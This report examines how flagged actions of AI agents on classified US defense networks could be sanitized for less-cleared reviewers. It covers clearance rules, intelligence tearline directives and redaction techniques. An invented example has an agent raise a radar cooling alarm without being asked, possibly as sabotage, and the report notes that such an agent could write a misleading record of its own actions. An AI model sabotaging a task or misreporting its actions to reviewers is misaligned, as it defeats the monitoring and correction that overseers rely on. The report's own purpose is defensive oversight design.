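# Sanitizing flagged AI actions so that less-cleared reviewers can audit them

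## Why flagged actions on classified networks lack reviewers

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks in many steps. It reads files, runs commands and acts on the results with little human direction. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, uses agents on its networks and is extending them to classified networks. Nobody can watch every step an agent takes, so an operator may rely on a monitor, often a second AI model, to read the agent's activity and mark whatever looks wrong. A flagged action is one that a monitor or a person has marked for human review.

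Ideally, a reviewer would work from the full record of the flagged action: the task, the agent's stated reasoning, its commands, their results and the reason for the flag. On a classified network, that record is usually classified too, and few people have both permission to read it and the knowledge to judge it. One remedy is to sanitize the record by removing or rewriting the protected information so that people with lower clearances can read what remains. Intelligence agencies do something similar when they put the substance of a report below a "tearline" for wider release. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the whole scheme on defense agents, so most of the evidence concerns its parts or similar older practices.

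### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The American classification system ranks information by the harm its disclosure could do. Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets three levels: Confidential, where disclosure could damage national security; Secret, where the damage could be serious; and Top Secret, where it could be exceptionally grave. To read information at any of these levels, a person needs a clearance, which is a government finding that the person is trustworthy enough. GAO, the audit office for Congress, describes the process in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). An agency opens a case, an investigator looks into the applicant's past, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. Vetting continues afterwards. Under the current reforms, a moderate tier of investigation supports clearances up to Secret, and a high tier supports Top Secret.

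A clearance alone does not entitle someone to read a particular classified record. The executive order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, which means that someone with authority over the information has determined that the person needs it for an official task. For example, an analyst of foreign submarines with a Top Secret clearance has no need-to-know for the maintenance log of an American radar.

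Compartments further reduce the number of people who can review a flagged action. A compartment is a restriction within a classification level that limits access to people approved for one program or source. Much of what the government learns from sensitive intelligence sources is held as "sensitive compartmented information", and some weapons and operations are covered by "special access programs". Each compartment has its own list of approved readers, so even a person with the highest clearance cannot read its contents without being on that list.

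Agents probably make this worse. A human analyst tends to work for years within the same few compartments. An agent that combines sources might draw on several compartments in one task, and a reviewer would need approval for every one of them to read its full record. This is an inference from the access rules. Public accounts of defense agents contain very little about who reviews their records or what those reviewers may read.

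### What agents do on defense networks

The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by "impact level". The upper levels are IL5 for controlled but unclassified information, IL6 for classified data, and IL7 for top secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). On May 1, 2026, the department announced that eight companies had agreed to deploy their technology at IL6 and IL7. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were yet authorized to operate at those levels.

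Those agreements are about AI capabilities in general, and a model that only answers questions creates less to review than an agent that changes things. The figure of "hundreds of thousands" of agents deployed in five months comes from the same announcement, but it refers to GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose platform, which runs at IL5 and so holds nothing classified. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, complained of being unable to build agents on that platform at all.

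The evidence for classified systems is patchier. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that Google's agents would begin on unclassified networks, where most users are, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). News of a joint task force of US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, followed in May. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relies on reporting by Politico, describes the task force's job as assessing how to put commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks, a plan that was then at an early stage.

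The clearest case of agents meant for sensitive military work is Agent Network, which the Department of War unveiled on June 25, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems and produce options for commanders within seconds. The sources they scan are the kind that are kept in compartments. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The announcement mentions testing "throughout development and fielding", so it is better read as describing a system the department is still building than a finished one.

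By September the department was also replacing the AI models on its classified networks. It had clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had designated it a supply-chain risk. Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest was due to move by the end of the month. Vincent reported that users of the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control program built on Palantir's software, were by then working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Reviewers who had learned how Anthropic's model tends to go wrong presumably had to learn how the two new ones do.

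The Army gives the most detailed account of agents acting inside a military network, in DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April. The task force built agents for particular cyber jobs, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and by October had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of them. The agents train in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Human operators check and retrain them, and over time let them work in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that no agent had yet strayed and that the command intends to reduce the guardrails gradually as the agents learn. The article does not give the classification level of the systems involved.

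A team led by Captain Ryan Hetrick worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, which reports this from a November conference, also doesn't say which network the agent ran on. Congress has been told little more than the public. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had answered earlier requests with no details of the classified-network contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". There is good evidence that frontier models run on classified networks and that the department wants agents there, but there are no public figures for how many agents work at Secret or Top Secret, or how many of their actions anyone flags.

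### OpenAI's cleared staff

The companies that make the models are an obvious source of reviewers, since their researchers know best how the models misbehave. OpenAI promised in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026) that its engineers with clearances would work alongside the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. OpenAI also said it would run its own "safety stack" around the model, including classifiers that it can update, and would deploy only through the cloud.

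This provides for technical oversight by people with clearances, but leaves out details that matter for review. The company did not say how many researchers would take part, whether they would see individual flagged actions or only general statistics, or how they would get approval for particular compartments. According to a March 2 update, the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services and that any such work would need a new agreement. Under those terms, the plan that Cyber Command and the NSA were considering in May could not bring OpenAI's models onto NSA networks without such an agreement.

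Later disclosures add detail but no numbers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an amended contract, dated February 27, that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The contract allows for OpenAI engineers in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, which may well contain any rules on who checks the system's behavior and with what access. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' equivalents of OpenAI's classified-network contract, so we can't conclude much from the comparison yet.

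The final terms of the OpenAI contract are only partly public, and even the released text is uncertain. One version asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was a draft and that the company had rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which OpenAI announced in July, sets out principles that also cover its existing defense work. It restates the bans on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on high-stakes automated decisions, but adds nothing about cleared researchers.

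### How many people could do the reviewing

Fewer than half of the people eligible for a US security clearance hold jobs that require classified information. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, reports that roughly 5.5 million people were eligible in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, up from about 4.6 million in fiscal 2021. Eligibility means only that a person has passed the vetting. The number "in access", meaning people whose jobs require classified information, has stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million for several years. The growth has been mostly among people who are eligible but have no access, a group of more than 3 million that includes some who have left the service or changed jobs.

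These figures give only a rough size for the pool. They come from a chart that covers only the Department of War's military, civilian and contractor personnel. The chart appears in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. According to a footnote, it excludes four intelligence agencies that the department oversees: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Those agencies probably have many people with both compartmented access and technical training. However, the eligible total still includes people who have left.

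Adding new people takes months. Published figures differ considerably with which part of the process they measure and whether they exclude the slowest tenth of cases, as the government's traditional method does. The first three rows below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and the last comes from a second ClearanceJobs article.

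| Measure | Period | Cases counted | Secret tier | Top Secret tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background investigation only | April–June 2026 | All | 57 days | 82 days |
| Background investigation only | April–June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 49 days | 67 days |
| Whole process, from initiation to decision | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Processing of contractors' clearances | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |

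The investigation figures are for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts about 95% of federal background investigations, according to GAO. About two dozen other agencies also conduct them, including several intelligence organizations. The tiers are slightly broader than the clearances because each also covers some positions of public trust. The council's supplement gives the quarter's investigation times as 40 and 60 days, but its main report gives 49 and 67 days for the fastest 90%.

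By either count, investigations have become much quicker. The fastest 90% of high-tier cases took 157 days in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The improvement may not last, because the supplement also shows pending investigations growing from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter. Comparisons with earlier years may be unreliable, because GAO found that much of the timeliness data reported to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. The main cause was a faulty method of calculation, which officials said they had corrected for data from fiscal 2025 onward.

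The contractor row is probably the most relevant to AI expertise, since much of that expertise is in private companies. A researcher at an AI company who applied for a Top Secret clearance in late 2025 could expect to wait seven months or more, an estimate that excludes the slowest tenth of applicants. None of these times includes the later wait for approval to access a particular compartment.

A reviewer therefore needs the right clearance, approval for the right compartment, and the ability to understand what the agent did. That understanding takes two skills. The reviewer must be able to read an agent's record, which means knowing what its commands do, how far to trust its stated reasoning, and what models of that kind tend to get wrong. The reviewer must also know the system the agent acted on, such as a payroll database or a radar. Many people have a clearance and one of these skills,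 but few have the whole combination. There appears to be no public count of those who do, and the totals above can't be used to derive one because they don't record compartments or occupations.

The limited evidence available suggests the numbers are small. Task Force Lexington began with nearly a dozen people for all its work on agents, and OpenAI does not say how many cleared researchers it has. ClearanceJobs is more hopeful about the same workforce data. It says employers often face a matching problem rather than a true shortage, because so many people who have passed the vetting are not in cleared jobs. If enough AI engineers are among those 3 million, finding them may be better than sanitizing flagged actions. But returning to cleared work would restore only their general access to classified material, and each would still need approval for the relevant compartment.

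### An invented example: the radar alarm

This report uses one invented example throughout. An agent on a Top Secret network clears the maintenance orders for a radar site, as its operator instructed. It also raises the threshold of a cooling alarm from 70 to 85 °C, which nobody asked for, and cites a supplier's bulletin in its stated reasoning. A monitor flags the change. The site, the radar model, its temperatures and its mission dates are all secret, so even the two numbers in the flagged command are protected.

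A cooling alarm warns staff that equipment is running too hot. An agent could issue the same command to raise the alarm's threshold for three different reasons. The change may be sensible, if the supplier has found that the old setting produced false alarms and the bulletin applies to this radar. It may be an honest error, such as applying advice meant for a different model. Or it may be sabotage, a deliberate action against the purpose of the agent's task, intended here to let the radar overheat unnoticed, perhaps just before a mission.

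A fully cleared reviewer, meaning a person with permission to read the full record, could open the bulletin and compare it with the radar's model and safe temperatures. That person needs a Top Secret clearance, a need-to-know for this site, approval for the radar's compartment if it has one, and enough knowledge of both cooling systems and AI agents to understand the record. Suppose the people available are a cooling engineer with a Secret clearance and an AI researcher who has read thousands of agent records but has never worked on a radar. Together they may have all the skill the case requires, but neither is allowed to read the full record. The most anyone can lawfully show these less-cleared reviewers is a sanitized record, a version with the site, model, temperatures and dates removed or rewritten.

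## Tearlines and writing for release

American intelligence agencies often have to warn people who aren't cleared to read the intelligence behind the warning. If a secret informant reports a plot to attack a bridge, for example, the agency has to warn the local police without revealing the informant. It can put the warning in a separate part of its report, called a tearline, and send the police only that part. Aftergood (2012), in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*, explains that the name refers to tearing off the less sensitive part of a document, on paper or figuratively, to distribute it widely. Congress encouraged the practice in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required the president to issue guidelines for providing information in its most shareable form and gave tearlines as an example.

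Tearlines are probably the closest established model for sanitizing flagged AI actions. Their rules already settle many questions an audit scheme would face, such as who decides what to remove and how quickly they must do it.

### What Directive 209 requires

The main rules for tearlines are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, Intelligence Community Directive 209, which took effect in September 2012. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common policy for the intelligence agencies. The directive defines tearlines as portions of a report that give its substance "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". A tearline has looser distribution restrictions than the full report and, when possible, a lower classification. Its facts and judgments must be consistent with the full report.

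Reports that contain threat information should generally have a tearline from the start. The exceptions include the President's Daily Brief, National Intelligence Estimates and finished analyses that draw on all kinds of sources. Raw, unevaluated threat reports that identify particular Americans, domestic targets, places or methods of attack must come with an unclassified tearline. It must label the source "potentially credible" if the agency has grounds for thinking so, or "undetermined" if it doesn't know enough to judge.

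Authors may leave eight categories of information out of a tearline:

- information that identifies a source, and the operational information associated with it
- counterintelligence information
- information from a foreign government that supplied it under specific restrictions
- covert action information
- information from sensitive liaison sources, such as a partner country's intelligence service
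- sensitive compartmented information
- information that a court order bars from release
- anything else that the head of an agency specifically exempts, with the director's prior agreement

The directive permits these omissions but does not require them, which leaves much to the author's judgment. Some of the categories are very broad. For example, an author could leave out all information that comes from a compartment, which in some reports would be nearly everything.

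A recipient can request a tearline if a report came without one, or a fuller one if the tearline left out something they need. The directive describes the procedure only for intelligence agencies, so a police department would presumably have to go through one of them. The requesting agency writes to a designated contact at the originator, the agency that produced the report, and states what the tearline is for, who will receive it, and whether the request is routine or urgent. It may also propose wording, but nobody can use that wording until the originator approves it.

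The originator generally has seven calendar days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. Urgent requests are for imminent threats to U.S. persons or to the country, including its critical infrastructure, and the requester must justify the urgency. If the originator refuses, it must explain why within the same time limits. The requester can then appeal to the head of the originating agency or that person's senior designee. If agency heads can't settle a dispute, they can take it to the director. The directive sets no deadline for deciding an appeal.

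### Directive 208 and writing for release

Directive 208 covers how analysts write their reports. The original version, ODNI's *Write for Maximum Utility* (2008), built on an existing practice called "write-to-release", which it described as "proactive sanitization". Analysts using it protect sources and methods while drafting, so that most of the text can go to readers with lower clearances without further work.

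The 2008 directive suggested that analysts write more than one version of a report, use templates, or describe a source's reliability without describing the source. ODNI encouraged them to write the basic version without compartmented information and to add a note that a fuller version existed. Each tearline needed a unique identifier so that a reader with the right clearance could trace it to the full report. Where feasible, agencies were also to make tearlines that software could detach and automatically post on less classified networks.

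ODNI recognized that wide release could conflict with its own standards for analysis. Readers need to know how good the sources are, but describing a source well may identify it. As a compromise, the directive proposed a numerical scale or a broad statement of credibility, of the kind that unclassified terrorist-threat tearlines already used.

ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* replaced the 2008 version in January 2017. It is shorter and ranks its principles, with knowing the customer first, meeting analytic standards second and producing text that others can reuse third. For reuse, it recommends alternate versions, sanitized text, tearlines, searchable tags and portion marking (labeling each paragraph or similar unit with its own classification). When similar information of similar credibility exists at several classification levels, the analyst should use the least classified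 version. For instance, an analyst who can make a point with a commercial satellite photograph shouldn't use a secret one.

Both versions require a sanitized text to agree with the original in its facts, judgments, confidence levels and language about probability. If the original describes an attack as likely but with low confidence, the sanitized text can't call it certain or leave out the low confidence.

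The labels come from Directive 710, ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013). Authors must mark every portion of a classified document, including its title and metadata, and should avoid mixing restricted and unrestricted information in the same portion. When they restrict a report's distribution, they must also separate sources and methods from substance "as appropriate", using tearlines, writing for release or other sanitizing. The previous version, ODNI's *Classification and Control Markings System* (2009), did not contain that instruction.

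ODNI does not appear to have replaced the 2012, 2013 or 2017 versions of these directives. All three are in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list with a notice that intelligence policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". They were still on ODNI's own list in July 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no successors either.

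But the written rules may be a poor guide to current practice. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, ordered agencies not to share intelligence on the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand unless it was already public. CBS News' *Gabbard barred sharing intelligence on Russia-Ukraine negotiations with "Five Eyes" partners* reports that the order also restricted the material to the agencies that produced it. More recently, in The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter described a wider slowdown in sharing with Congress and across the government. Similar decisions could disrupt a scheme that depends on releasing sanitized records.

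### What each method costs the author

Sanitizing a finished report only when someone needs it avoids unnecessary work, but the requester has to wait while a person works out which details would expose the source, rewrites them and gets the result approved. RAND, a research organization that advises the military, found that analysts need time to write these adapted reports, according to Air Force Times' *Why the US needs to improve intelligence sharing on Russian military activities* (2019). This delay is a problem when the purpose of sharing is to get information to someone quickly.

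Working-level analysts carry most of the risk of deciding what to release, and could lose their clearances or jobs over a mistake, according to the Atlantic Council's *In brief* (2022), a set of proposals for sharing more intelligence with allies. Holding back too much is presumably safer for them, even when it makes the released version less useful.

Hurried sanitizing can also fail. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, as defense secretary, sent details of planned strikes on the Houthis in Yemen to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. He had received the plans in an email classified as Secret and closed to foreigners. In a statement to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, Hegseth said he had taken only "non-specific general details" that were unclassified or safe to declassify. The inspector general found that the message matched the classified operational information.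 Army Times' *IG finds Hegseth risked endangering Houthi mission with Signal use* (2025) quotes the finding that the strike plans "substantially restated details" from the email. This was far from a proper tearline process, and Hegseth had the authority to declassify information, but the case shows how far an author's idea of a harmless summary can differ from an inspector's.

Writing for release moves the work of sanitizing to the drafting stage. The author has to find out who might read the report and on which networks, keep sensitive and ordinary material in separate passages, and perhaps write two versions. Much of this effort is wasted if nobody else asks for the report. But the author still remembers which detail came from which source, and choosing safe wording at the start is easier than fixing unsafe wording later. Authors may also leave the most telling details out of every version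 to save trouble. ODNI tried to prevent this in 2008 by stating that the aim was not to produce everything at the lowest classification, and that some readers would still need a definitive assessment based on all the available intelligence.

### How well release has worked

There appears to be no public audit of how often agencies meet the seven-day and 24-hour deadlines, or of whether recipients find tearlines useful. The 2017 version of Directive 208 requires performance measures and annual reports from the agencies, but these don't seem to be public either. The available evidence is about related kinds of sharing, and most of it concerns delay and missing context.

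In March 2017, three inspectors general published a joint review of how agencies shared counterterrorism information, available from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Field staff in the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office complained that their reports were often approved late. Four other offices, including the privacy office, had two business days to clear each report, and incomplete figures suggested that they took less than one. Most of the delay seemed to come from the intelligence office's own review branch. The number of field staff trained to write reports had risen from 26 to 85, but the branch had not grown to match, and ten senior officers there reviewed everything. The office had no formal system for tracking reports under review. One product written jointly with three state centers took about two years.

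These were ordinary intelligence reports, so the figures can't be used to estimate how long a tearline takes. The staffing problem applies more readily to AI audits. If a fully cleared official has to approve every sanitized record of a flagged action, hiring additional reviewers with lower clearances will mostly lengthen that official's queue.

The other useful evidence concerns cyber threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a malware signature. They resemble agent records more than an informant's report does, because machines produce and read them in standard formats. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) covers how seven departments and offices shared them in 2023 and 2024. Overall, it found that sharing had improved and was generally timely and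 adequate.

Treasury officials said that indicators from other agencies were usually classified, which made them much less useful, and that declassified ones often came "without any accompanying context". Commerce found that many of the indicators it received through an automated, unclassified system lacked the information needed to tell whether they were still relevant. Defense components sometimes waited weeks for enough information to act. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it decided that the technology and staff costs outweighed any likely successes.

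Studies of sharing with allies describe a general bias toward withholding. Byman (2025) argues that the American release system puts security ahead of sharing and often excludes foreigners by default, even when the information doesn't involve highly sensitive sources. Radin, in *How Should the U.S. Military Share Secrets?*, points out that officials without prior approval to disclose something may be unable to reveal enough to explain why sharing it would be worthwhile. A less-cleared reviewer of an AI agent could face a similar problem, since it is hard to request a missing fact without knowing that it exists.

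### A reader who acts and a reader who audits

The police in the bridge example have to act on someone else's conclusion. They need to know the place, the time and how seriously to take the warning, but not who the informant is. Tearlines suit this kind of reader. National Intelligence University (2024) describes terrorism tearlines as providing "actionable warnings" while protecting sources and methods. Conclusions are usually the safest part of a report to release. According to Lawfare, Gioe and Morell also recommend that when agencies release intelligence to the public, they ideally publish their analytical judgments and hold back the underlying raw intelligence.

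A conclusion alone is of little use to an auditor, who needs the evidence behind it to work out how an action came about and whether the explanation for it holds up.

For the radar agent that raised the cooling alarm's threshold, a tearline might state that an agent changed a safety alarm during routine maintenance, that nobody had asked for the change, and that a monitor flagged it. An officer responsible for the site could act on this by restoring the old setting and suspending the agent. But it would give an AI researcher very little help in deciding whether the change was sensible, an honest error or sabotage, because that depends on the supplier's bulletin and on what the agent did before and after the change. Nearly all of that is operational information, which a tearline, as ODNI defines it, leaves out.

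The rule that a sanitized text must agree with the original doesn't solve this, because a tearline can be accurate in every statement and still omit the one fact that would change an auditor's mind. The rule does prevent a subtler mistake. The full record contains the agent's stated reason for raising the threshold, which may be false. If a sanitizer writes that the agent raised it "to follow a supplier's bulletin", they present the agent's claim as fact. The sanitized record would have to attribute the reason to the agent, just as a tearline has to keep the original's level of confidence.

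When the government audits itself, it usually gives auditors access to the records. Federal law gives GAO authority to request information from agencies, and FAS reported that a 2011 intelligence directive authorized GAO's access to certain intelligence information. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2025) found that GAO considered the department's handling of its requests effective, except that responses needed to be more timely when requests involved highly sensitive information. This practice counts somewhat against relying on tearlines, although direct access has problems too.

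The contrast is weaker if the less-cleared reviewer doesn't have to reach a verdict. Some reviewers might only choose whether to close a case or escalate it to a fully cleared reviewer. They would then be acting on a summary, as the police do. But closing a case means judging that the action was harmless, so the summary would still have to contain enough to support that judgment.

Audits would also need different tearline rules on approval and speed. Under Directive 209, the agency that produced a report approves the wording of its tearline and hears the first appeal against a refusal. That makes sense when the agency wants the police to stop an attack. In an audit, the office that runs the agent may prefer that nobody finds a fault, so someone outside that office should probably decide what the reviewers see. A week is also a long time to wait for a sanitized record if the radar's next mission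 is tomorrow, and even the 24-hour limit might be too slow.

The directives might not apply to such a record in any case. They bind the intelligence agencies, and Directive 710 excludes information unrelated to intelligence. A radar's maintenance log probably falls outside them, in which case the Department of War would have to write its own rules for sanitizing it.

### Why an agent's record may be easier to release

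Some of this pessimism is less warranted for AI agents, because an agent's record can follow a fixed format designed for release. A template doesn't solve the problem for an informant's report, because the agency can't choose what the informant learned. If only three people attended a meeting, an accurate account of it may expose the source however carefully someone writes it.

The developers of the software that records an agent's actions can decide in advance how to divide the record. Each step could have separate entries for the type of command, the system it affected, the values it changed and the result. The software could mark each entry with its own classification when writing it, which would be portion marking at a much finer scale than a paragraph. Much of this follows existing policy. The 2008 version of Directive 208 favored templates that reduce later editing, and Directive 209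 calls for machine-readable markings so that software can pass tearlines between networks of different classification.

A human author has to write every report with release in mind, but a designer could set up the format once for thousands of agent records. Nobody would need to remember afterwards which details were sensitive, and no analyst would have to risk a career over each release decision. Someone would still be responsible for the rules the software applies, and a mistake in those rules would affect every record.

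Cyber threat indicators already had standard formats and automated distribution, but recipients still complained about missing context. The Commerce and Justice Departments also said that agencies lacked a way to move indicators from classified sources onto unclassified systems. A format can make sensitive facts easy to find and remove, but reviewers may still need those facts. The radar's two alarm settings, for example, would still be secret even if they had their own entries.

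Writing for release relies on the author to describe events honestly. This is more of a problem with agents than with human authors, because the agent would be describing its own actions under review. An agent that had sabotaged the radar could write a well-organized record that was safe to release but misleading. Logging software that the agent can't alter should therefore record the commands and results, and the agent should write only the statement of its own reasoning.

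## Making a sanitized record of an agent's action

Once a monitor flags the changed cooling alarm, someone has to turn a Top Secret log into a version that the cooling engineer, who has a Secret clearance, may read. That person would split the record into parts, mark each part's classification, rewrite the protected parts, get the result approved and move it to a less classified network. Nobody appears to have published a complete procedure for an AI agent's records, but the individual steps have precedents in the rules for classified documents, in research on computer logs, and in software that hides private data from AI companies.

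### Splitting and marking the record

A less-cleared reviewer can read more of the record if the sanitizer splits it into parts smaller than the usual paragraphs. Suppose the radar is a fictional RX-40 at a fictional site, Harrow Point, and the flagged command is `set_alarm --host harrow-rx40 --sensor coolant_out --high 85`. The host is the computer that controls the radar, and its name reveals the site and the model. The 85 is the new temperature threshold. A sanitizer who treats the program, host, sensor and temperature as separate parts has to withhold only the host and the temperature, rather than the whole command. The agent's stated reasoning is harder to split, because any sentence in it may mix secrets with explanation.

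To mark a part, the sanitizer looks it up in a classification guide, which lists a program's classified facts and their levels. Executive Order 13526 requires agencies that make classification decisions to prepare these guides. A senior official or an official responsible for the information must approve each guide personally and in writing. An imaginary guide for the radar might list the site, the model, the operating temperatures and the mission dates as Top Secret, and ordinary maintenance procedures as Secret.

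Derivative classification, which applies an existing decision to a new document, accounts for nearly all classification. In fiscal 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The government stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data was so poor. If every entry in an agent's log needs a classification mark, people can't add the marks by hand.

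Language models might do some of the sanitizing. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to redact business documents according to rules that a user writes in ordinary language. A larger model produced the rules and worked examples used in training. The small model goes through a document in chunks, removes whatever the rules cover, and gives a reason for each removal, citing the relevant rule. If a classification guide replaced the business rules, an approver could check each removal against the guide entry cited for it. This would be useful only if the model made few enough mistakes, and the approver couldn't use the reasons to find secrets the model missed, because they cover only what it removed.

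Checking parts one at a time also misses facts that are sensitive only in combination. Arunagiri and colleagues give the example of a plot of land whose dimensions become sensitive when they appear with its location. The executive order lets an agency classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a classified connection that none of them reveals alone. In the radar's record, the supplier, the type of sensor and the date of the bulletin might each be harmless but together identify the model. Someone therefore has to assess the whole record again after marking its parts.

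### The Pentagon's pilot of automated classification

The Pentagon is testing software that might eventually help with marking. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a small-scale deployment is due within six months. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made.

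ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* gives the deadline as 180 days, or early April 2027. The secretary of the Air Force runs the pilot, and the under secretary for intelligence and security oversees it.

According to an Air Force notice from August, the department wants the system because hundreds of officials classify information with outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. It has looked for such a tool before. Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) described a request for software that would suggest a document's classification and automatically redact it for readers cleared to see only part of it. Such redaction is closer to sanitizing than anything in the public descriptions of ACME.

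The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on releasing classified records, discussed an Air Force briefing on ACME in November (*PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*). The Defense Department was rolling out the system two weeks later, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). No results seem to be public yet.

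The most useful product for an audit scheme would be an up-to-date classification guide that software can query. A sanitizer could then automatically check each entry in an agent's log against the guide, though it would still have to rewrite the protected entries so that reviewers can follow them.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human labeling errors but might also misclassify information faster. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use. An auditor would want to know, because a model that helps classify information also affects what reviewers may see. If the agent under review runs on the same model, the review is less independent than it looks.

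### Rewriting the protected parts

Deletion is the safest way to protect a fact, but it leaves the reviewer with the least information. If the sanitizer removed the host and the temperature without marking the gaps, the flagged command would become `set_alarm --sensor coolant_out`, which doesn't show that the agent changed anything. The sanitizer should at least note what kind of information it removed.

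Generalization replaces a fact with a broader one that is also true. Harrow Point becomes "a radar site", and the change from 70 to 85 °C becomes "an increase of 10 to 20 °C". The engineer still knows the direction and rough size of the change but can't compare the new threshold with the radar's limits.

A consistent placeholder is a label that stands for the same thing wherever it appears. If a computer is labeled HOST-1 throughout the record, the AI researcher can see that the agent changed an alarm on the same computer whose maintenance orders it was handling. If every hidden name becomes "REDACTED", the researcher can't tell whether the agent strayed onto a different computer.

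A realistic substitute is an invented value in the same format as the real one, such as `north-ax12` for the host's name. It keeps the command in its normal form, so people and software can read it as usual. This works well for names, serial numbers and passwords, because a reviewer rarely needs the real values. It is dangerous for measurements. If the sanitizer replaced 70 and 85 °C with 40 and 55 °C, the engineer might well conclude that the new threshold was safe. Any substitute therefore needs a label so that nobody treats it as evidence.

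Free summary describes the events in new words, for example "While processing maintenance orders, the agent raised the threshold of a cooling alarm." This is easy to read and may be the only practical method for a passage with a secret in every sentence. But it loses the exact commands and often their order, and the writer decides which details matter. It should probably be used only for the agent's stated reasoning, with the log's structure preserved everywhere else.

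### Why plain labels break an agent's record

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that structure matters. It describes software that sits between an agent's local system and the company that runs its model. The software hides file paths, email addresses, passwords and similar details before the record reaches the company, and restores the real values when the agent runs a command locally. The reader of the masked record is therefore a model that has to continue the task, not an auditor.

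Xia and Park gave four models the same 200 tasks with differently masked records:

| Version of the record | Tasks completed, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.5–100% |
| Generic labels, such as PATH | 2.5% for every model |
| Labels with a category and a unique code | 20.5–38.5% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5–100% |

SlotGuard did better because it keeps the parts of a value that help a reader understand it. For example, it turns the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into a label for the main folder, followed by `/legal/`, a label for the sensitive document, and `.pdf`. This hides Alice, her company and the subject of the file, but the model can still tell it is a PDF in a legal folder. SlotGuard replaces passwords and access keys with invented values in the same format, because a label such as API_KEY can lead a model to think the key is missing, or make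 the command invalid.

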